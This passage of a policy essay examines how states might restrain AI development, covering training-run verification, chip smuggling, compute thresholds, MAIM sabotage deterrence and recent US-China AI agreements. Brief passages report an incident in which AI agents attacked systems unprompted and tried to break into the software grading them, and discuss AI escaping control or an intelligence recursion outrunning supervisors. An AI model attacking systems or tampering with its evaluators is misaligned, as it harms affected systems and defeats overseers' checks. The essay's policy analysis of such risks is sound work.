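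*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads were still not ready in December 2026. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. People would then lose access to existing models as well as new ones, which would make a pause much more disruptive. Better monitoring would let the data centres reopen to run existing models while training remained paused.

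Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because inspectors may not be able to find a rogue data centre. Barnett thinks governments could follow new chips from the factory fairly easily, but would struggle to find those already sold. Even good records might miss enough chips to train a frontier model. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, 10,000 are missing, which is the lower of Barnett's two figures for the number needed.

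### Where the chips are now

Most AI computing power is still easy to find because it sits in relatively few large data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States. But they also report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so even a small untracked share amounts to more computing power each year.

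Trade figures suggest that many chips have already reached China despite export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips. They probably went to many buyers, but together they would be enough for a frontier training run.

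In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted a shipment of AI servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap in the trade figures. In November the United States issued rules requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, which describes the rules, also found Chinese companies offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. Stricter enforcement has costs for the countries involved. Banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

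Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right that export controls leak. A treaty would change the situation somewhat, because China would have agreed to account for its chips. But if China wanted to cheat, it would start with a stock of chips that appears on no official list.

Chinese companies do not yet offer a full substitute. Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, found that Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and that its best chips are less energy-efficient. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. As Chinese production grows, the United States will find it harder to withhold chips from China. It could still count Chinese-made chips, because chip factories are huge and few, but it would need access to the factories in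 China instead of Taiwanese sales records.

### Enough access to check is enough to spy

In principle, governments could solve most of these problems by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they hardly ever do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who sees enough to be sure a state is complying may also see things that would help an enemy attack it.

Their model has two requirements. Inspections must be thorough enough to make cheating a bad bet, and they must not reveal so much that the other side gains a dangerous military advantage. Let t be the chance that inspectors detect a violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile at some minimum, t_min, and inspections become too revealing above some maximum, t_max. The two sides can reach an agreement if:

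t_min ≤ t_max

If spies and satellites can provide t_min without the other side's help, the states don't need inspectors and the problem disappears. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way.

Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating on an AI pause and would lose 50 if its rival caught it. Inspectors then need at least a 20% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. If AI becomes more valuable and the gain from cheating rises to 40, they need an 80% chance, which requires more intrusive inspections. If the state can safely allow only inspections with a 50% chance of detecting a violation, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second.

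Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to show that Iraq had disarmed would have revealed how Saddam guarded himself. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

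Careful design can reduce the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets. When the superpowers negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own bases. The negotiators settled for much less access. At one Soviet missile factory, American inspectors could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

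Coe and Vaynman also explain why some activities are easier to inspect than others. Plants that produce fissile material are large, few and slow. Turning the material into bombs is quick and could happen at many military bases, so a ban on it would require far more intrusive inspections. Training a frontier model resembles producing fissile material because it takes months and a large site. Running or modifying a finished model is more like assembling a bomb. This supports limiting training instead of use, although a large data centre may hold many more unrelated secrets than a uranium plant.

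The theory leaves out much of domestic politics. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible by leaving a rival unsure what to expect. States that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored treaty as insurance, while states that had expected deception may take a chance on one with intensive verification. An AI agreement may therefore depend partly on political events that engineers can't bring about.

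### Daley's case: declaring large training runs

Daley applies these ideas to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. Undeclared runs above a set threshold would be illegal. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that are hard to alter secretly. A joint technical body would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips and could ask for access when the two did not match. Each country would get warning of what the other was doing, which is useful if both fear surprise and neither expects a small lead to last.

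Daley's first warning, which follows from Coe and Vaynman's theory, is that checking compliance could reveal sensitive information. To establish how large a run was, monitors may need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are working on. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley compares this with biotechnology, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking for weapons may learn valuable commercial secrets.

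The second warning is that better monitoring tools also make spying easier. Regular reports of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in the reports might show how reliable its equipment is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power data and job advertisements, then store everything until more capable AI could extract more from it. A government therefore has to consider what its rival might learn from today's reports in five years.

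The third concerns how much certainty is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that governments settled this politically, as in the 1963 dispute over test inspections. Scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and called any remaining chance of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides had real technical arguments, but the science did not determine which risk was acceptable.

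A similar argument over AI has already begun. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys its own laws. People who assume this may treat every gap in monitoring as a reason to reject an agreement.

Daley mainly argues that these problems make each other worse. Suppose Beijing, worried about espionage, reports only monthly totals of chip use. American analysts use AI to compare the totals with power data and work out some of the missing detail. Beijing notices and switches to quarterly totals. Washington is now less sure it would spot a six-week training run, and senators who oppose the agreement insist on visits to Chinese data centres. Beijing sees the demand as proof that the real purpose was spying. Each side has acted reasonably, but they are further from agreement than when they started.

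This could happen, but the missile sensor is evidence that a better tool can also bring two sides closer together. Inspectors learned what they needed to know from it and very little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have this property, which he calls filterability, and wants the inspected country to be able to check what information the monitors collect and keep. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks. No one knows whether such methods would withstand a government's intelligence services.

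Joint experiments could settle some technical disputes before politicians take fixed positions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American experts disagreed over how to estimate the size of Soviet tests from a distance. In 1988 each superpower let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better measurements. Panda therefore recommends doing the technical work for AI now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Daley points out that scientists took two decades to develop monitoring for the complete nuclear test ban, and AI is changing too quickly for the work to take that long.

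### A threshold that loses force

Daley's agreement also needs a compute threshold, and any threshold will go out of date. Suppose the two countries set it at 10^26 operations. The largest training runs had probably passed this level by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, which is realistic for a leading 2023 design, a run of this size would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

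Now suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27:

10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 4 × 10^24

A developer could then build a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover with only about 1,100 of the same chips, and would not have to declare it. A training run just below the threshold would produce a model as capable as one that had once required 2.7 × 10^27 operations.

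A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is a cautious estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which this compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* also accounts for the training that models receive after they have learned to predict text. Its best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the 60-fold estimate in its title, but also a median of 16-fold.

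| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same capability after three years | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 29 |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 | 1, for about two weeks |

These rates are different from the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman (2026) measured for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, which is a fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model. That price also depends on hardware and on what companies charge. Developers can also use more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. The price can therefore fall while training compute rises, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a training threshold goes out of date.

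The lower rows of the table may exaggerate what a small hidden cluster could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI calculates that, for runs of 10^23 operations, the paper's results imply that the computing needed for a given performance falls only 2.2-fold a year, although the experiments were far smaller than that. Epoch AI suspects that much of the remaining progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. If so, progress might slow once developers could no longer train stronger models, but it would probably not stop, because smaller models could still learn from existing ones.

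The compute needed for a given AI capability can halve in a year. Nuclear inspectors have never faced such a rapid change in the amount of material needed for a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's figure for the approximate amount needed to make a bomb is 25 kilograms, half as much.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could do this whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. Barnett thinks that governments would also have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months. Inspectors might interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. This would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves,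 and it would require governments to control ideas, which have been harder to contain than uranium.

### What verification can add

Verification can give a state time to respond. A run that occupies 29,000 chips for 100 days leaves several weeks to notice it, demand an explanation and threaten a penalty. But if training becomes 27 times as efficient, the same chips could finish an equivalent run in under four days. As Daley says, detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Inspectors would therefore need continuous records during training and a fast way to challenge suspicious runs. The two governments would also have to agree on the consequences beforehand.

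Verification can also make governments less likely to assume the worst. Reliable monitoring could provide the trust two states lack in an assurance problem, where each would comply if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by cheating whatever the other does, monitoring helps only if cheating brings a serious penalty.

Verification cannot give rival governments a shared interest in restraint. A country that is behind would probably welcome early warning of its rival's training runs. A country that is ahead and expects its advantage to become permanent would have good reason to refuse to give it, because the warning would give its rival a chance to catch up. Panda notes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, although technology also limited what inspectors could do. Better chips and sensors could make an AI agreement easier to keep, but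 both governments would have to want one first.

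## Could states restrain each other by threat instead of treaty?

Unlike a treaty, a threat doesn't need the other government's agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a plan based on such threats, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under the plan, a state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would have its AI projects disabled by those rivals before it could succeed, and the expectation of this would deter every state from trying.

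### Why states might sabotage each other's AI

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might make their nuclear deterrents useless.
2. The rivals could not rely on its promise not to use this power against them.
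3. The likeliest route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.
4. People would barely supervise this research, so the state might lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.
5. Rivals would therefore want to sabotage the project, and they could. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres, companies with lax security and a fragile supply of chips.

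A rival would escalate in stages, starting with spying and covert interference with training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the other side a chance to back down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed using force against data centres in 2023, as David Abecassis recalls in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted countries to agree to halt frontier AI and to be willing to bomb a data centre run in breach of that agreement. MAIM could begin without any agreement, although Hendrycks and his co-authors hope it would lead to one.

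For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see an AI project and do it serious damage. Its owners must know what would provoke an attack, and they must not respond to one with all-out war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends measures to help, such as telling rivals in advance how attacks would escalate, opening data centres to inspection and building them far from cities.

### Preventing a weapon is different from deterring its use

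The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | Using a weapon | Acquiring one |
| When a state carries it out | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What the rival loses | Its cities | At first, only its AI project |
| Why it might be stable | Neither side can disarm the other by striking first | Each side can cripple the other's project by striking first |
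| Does it depend on knowing who attacked? | Yes | No |
| What counts as success | No one ever carries out the threat | Dangerous projects are delayed, even if some attacks take place |

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, thinks the fourth difference invalidates the comparison. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that the superpowers did not attack each other during the Cold War because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and say their case rests on the features of AI. They cite as their precedent the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force.

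A threat to stop a project also has to be much more reliable than a threat to punish. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a successful bid for dominance and lose *C* if its rivals stopped it, compared with never having tried. If they would succeed with probability *p*, the bid is a bad bet only when:

p > G ÷ (G + C)

If a state risks losing its cities, the loss (C) might be ten times the gain (G), and a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If it risks only its AI project, the gain might be ten times the loss, and rivals need more than a 90% chance of sabotaging the project successfully. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another colleague made a similar point in an earlier RAND critique. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

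Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project, because the rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose safer research methods to avoid an attack, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. This is reasonable, but it makes MAIM less than its name implies, since it would only slow a race already under way.

### How much time did strikes on nuclear programmes buy?

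Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. When the Gulf War began in 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors did far more than the bombing to end the programme. Israel had more success in Syria. It destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have replaced it.

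Iran provides the most recent evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before June 2025 and reported no diversion of uranium. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign.

Estimates of the resulting delay varied widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated "maybe a few months" (Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). The Pentagon soon said one to two years, without giving evidence (Middle East Eye's *US strikes degraded Iran nuclear programme by up to two years*, 2025). Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said "many years" (CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

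The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. After more than two months of bombing, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, according to a Reuters report relayed by Middle East Eye (2026). Their estimate was three to six months before June 2025, and they raised it to between nine months and a year after the first strikes. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

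According to American figures, two campaigns of strikes had added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to finish a bomb once it decided to build one. The figures don't show when Iran would have had a bomb without the strikes, because American and Israeli intelligence had given no sign before June 2025 that Iran was moving closer to that decision.

The strikes also made the programme harder to see. By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan but never let inspectors in. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. This is a bad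 sign for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects, because the first successful attack would give the victim a strong reason to hide whatever it built next.

A six-month delay might matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons, since leads in AI have been short so far. An attack could let the attacker catch up or pull ahead. The victim would then have the same reason to attack, and both might move more slowly as a result. Abecassis has seen this happen repeatedly in tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. In the games described in the MIRI essay, covert sabotage slowed both sides, but nothing either side tried halted AI development. These exercises are weak evidence about real governments, but their results match the nuclear record, where sabotage mostly delayed programs rather than ending them.

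A more basic problem with the precedent is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it. Today China could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons.

### Could an attacker do enough damage?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

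Destroying part of a rival's computing power usually delays a training run. If the run would take 100 days and an attacker destroys a fraction *f* of the chips, the remaining chips need about 100 ÷ (1 − f) days. According to the MIRI essay, Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Losing the same share of chips would extend the run to about 112 days. Losing half would extend it to 200 days, and losing 90% to 1,000.

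Even the largest of these losses might not hold a developer back for long. A country that lost 90% of its million chips would still have 100,000, which may be enough for a frontier training run. If better algorithms cut the compute required to a third each year, a developer could make up for that loss in about two years without buying more chips. It could also restart an interrupted run from a saved copy. The attack would do more harm to a recursion, in which AIs do the AI research, because thousands of them would need chips to run on as well as for their experiments.

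Cutting the power to a data centre is also harder than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether American authorities could cut power to an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. They found that officials could not lawfully do so quickly, and that backup power had kept data centres running when grid connections failed in two recent events. A foreign attacker would ignore the law but would still have to overcome the backup power.

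### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects in the MIRI essay that this may be too late, since some researchers think a recursion could move too quickly to notice and respond to. A state could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Drawing the line earlier is hard because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too.

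Rivals would have to see all this from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

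Hendrycks and Khoja have two main answers. The first is that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. The second is that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating an attack would have to be.

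The second answer is weaker than the first. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, even if they disagreed about the right response, but a recursion might go unnoticed outside the AI company where it happened. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency would probably have worse information, and would have to use it to decide whether to start a conflict.

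### Striking early, and striking what civilians use

Mazarr also worries that a state that completed superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any attack. Developers would therefore have reason to work quickly and in secret, and their rivals would have reason to attack early, on whatever evidence they had. He and his RAND colleagues call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

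Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They also reject the RAND critics' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They are right that governments may consider sabotage whether or not it has a name. But an announced policy could still make sabotage more likely by leading each government to expect an attack and to see its own as legitimate.

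An attack would also harm civilians, since the same data centres may serve businesses and public services. Building them far from cities protects people nearby from an explosion, but hospitals could still lose their software. The more an economy depends on AI, the more an attack on a data centre looks like an attack on the country, and the harder it is for the victim's government to limit its response. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, would instead use deterrence to protect essential AI infrastructure, by threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks it.

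Fighting between nuclear powers can stay limited. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the conflict ended within days, though Perry World House notes that it escalated quickly. A campaign to keep a rival from ever building superintelligence would probably have to last much longer.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress and make their societies harder to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive attacks. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Stronger defences would reduce the temptation to strike first, but they would also protect a project whose owners were about to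 lose control of it.

Abecassis prefers to keep deterrence but draw the red line earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. That would give rivals more warning, but it would also stop many useful AI projects along with the dangerous ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he later wrote with Scher and other colleagues, proposes a negotiated halt that would preserve access to existing AI.

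### If no single step is worth a war

MAIM makes most sense if AI's military value jumps, because the jump gives rivals both a reason to attack and a moment to do it. Suppose that war would do a state 50 units of harm and domination by its rival would do 100. If the rival's next AI system brings a 60% chance of domination, doing nothing carries an expected harm of 60, so war would be less harmful. Now suppose the same danger builds up over 30 improvements, each adding two percentage points. Waiting for one more improvement adds only 2 units of expected harm and gives the state time to catch up, so its leaders could sensibly choose to wait many times in a row.

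Catching up matters because a large gap in capability threatens a state. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could open the gap suddenly. Their plan therefore depends on a recursion being fast enough to leave rivals behind but slow enough for those rivals to detect and stop.

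Mazarr expects no such moment, because he thinks superintelligence will come in many small steps and reach some fields long before others. He says most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest that they also see a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If this view is right, most improvements will look like ordinary commercial products, and a government that bombed a data centre over one of them would struggle to convince anyone that it had acted in self-defence.

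Some military advantages could still appear suddenly. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. An attack on the companies' data centres after the discovery would not have erased knowledge of those weaknesses.

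## Which kinds of restraint are within reach

A government that would never agree to stop developing AI might still agree to warn its rival about an accident. The table lists seven forms of restraint, starting with the least demanding.

| Measure | What a state gives up | What its rival must be able to check | View of AI that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Some secrecy about its accidents | Nothing | A rival could mistake an AI accident for an attack |
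| Shared testing practice | Some knowledge of how it finds dangerous abilities in models | Very little, since each side can repeat the tests on its own models | Both countries face the same dangers from criminals and from systems that escape control |
| Declared training runs | Surprise | That no large run goes undeclared | A sudden jump would be dangerous, but a small lead is not decisive |
| Mandatory delay before a stronger model is used | Weeks or months of each new model's work | What developers do with models inside their own offices | AI that helps build better AI could outrun the people supervising it |
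| Compute cap | The largest new models | The size of every large training run | Danger grows mainly with scale, and existing models supply much of the economic benefit |
| Pause | All more capable models, for a time | Small runs as well as large ones, and probably some research | The next models could be catastrophic, and extra time would make them safer |
| Permanent ban | All future gains from more capable AI | The same as for a pause, indefinitely | No amount of safety work would make such systems acceptable |

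A hotline and shared tests make sense on almost any view of AI, because they leave rival countries as strong as before. A cap or a pause makes sense only if more capable AI endangers the country that owns it as well as its rivals. Someone who sees AI purely as a way to win wars will want their own country to have more of it.

The measures that require the least sacrifice from states are sometimes harder to check. A state gives up less by accepting a 90-day delay than a compute cap, but the delay is harder to verify because nobody outside a company can see which model its researchers are using, whereas satellites can detect a large data centre.

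### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only on measures near the top of the table. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses AI (both quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert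 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The United States and China may next cooperate on testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the speech, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

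In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. They are not arms control, because they don't limit what either country may develop or change the balance of AI power, and neither country can enforce them or verify that the other complies. Lonergan thinks such measures suit two governments that fear an accidental war but still intend to compete. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

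Lonergan's distinction is sound, so the channel could succeed even if both countries keep racing, but it is also weak evidence that a cap or a pause will follow. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty but nine years before they first capped their missiles.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline for AI incidents may be harder to use, because the caller might have to admit that its system had escaped control and attacked the other country's computers. A government would probably make that call only if it expected the victim to trace the attack anyway, or if it needed help stopping the attack.

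### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

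Most of the evidence for the new agreement comes from Bessent. In the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account reports no agreement on military decisions and does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account either. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

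If both leaders did make the promise, they gave up little. Few commanders want a machine to start a war for them, and the word "major" exempts smaller engagements. Neither country could check whether an officer on the other side had weighed an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise might still help in a crisis by making each side less afraid that the other had handed the decision to software.

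The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the large disagreements that remained. Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

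### A slower pace at home

Most of the proposals made in 2026 to slow AI down came from inside the American industry. In late July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed within days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone (text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

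The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called their language careful and slightly vague. That wording probably made it easier for people with different views of a pause to sign. The tools they wanted would be useful for declared training runs, delays and caps.

By then the US government had already delayed several models without a law written for the purpose. Fortune reports that after the June export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials found that the model had similar capabilities. The delay limited customers' access but did not stop OpenAI from using the model to develop the next one.

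In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply since the summer, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The incident involved OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the agents also tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

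Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He considered today's models worth studying and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

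The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
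- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members who oversee all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that it does nothing about autonomous weapons and could give companies an excuse to cut unprofitable spending. In terms of the table, the accord is shared testing practice among companies instead of states, and it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

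### How a waiting period would work

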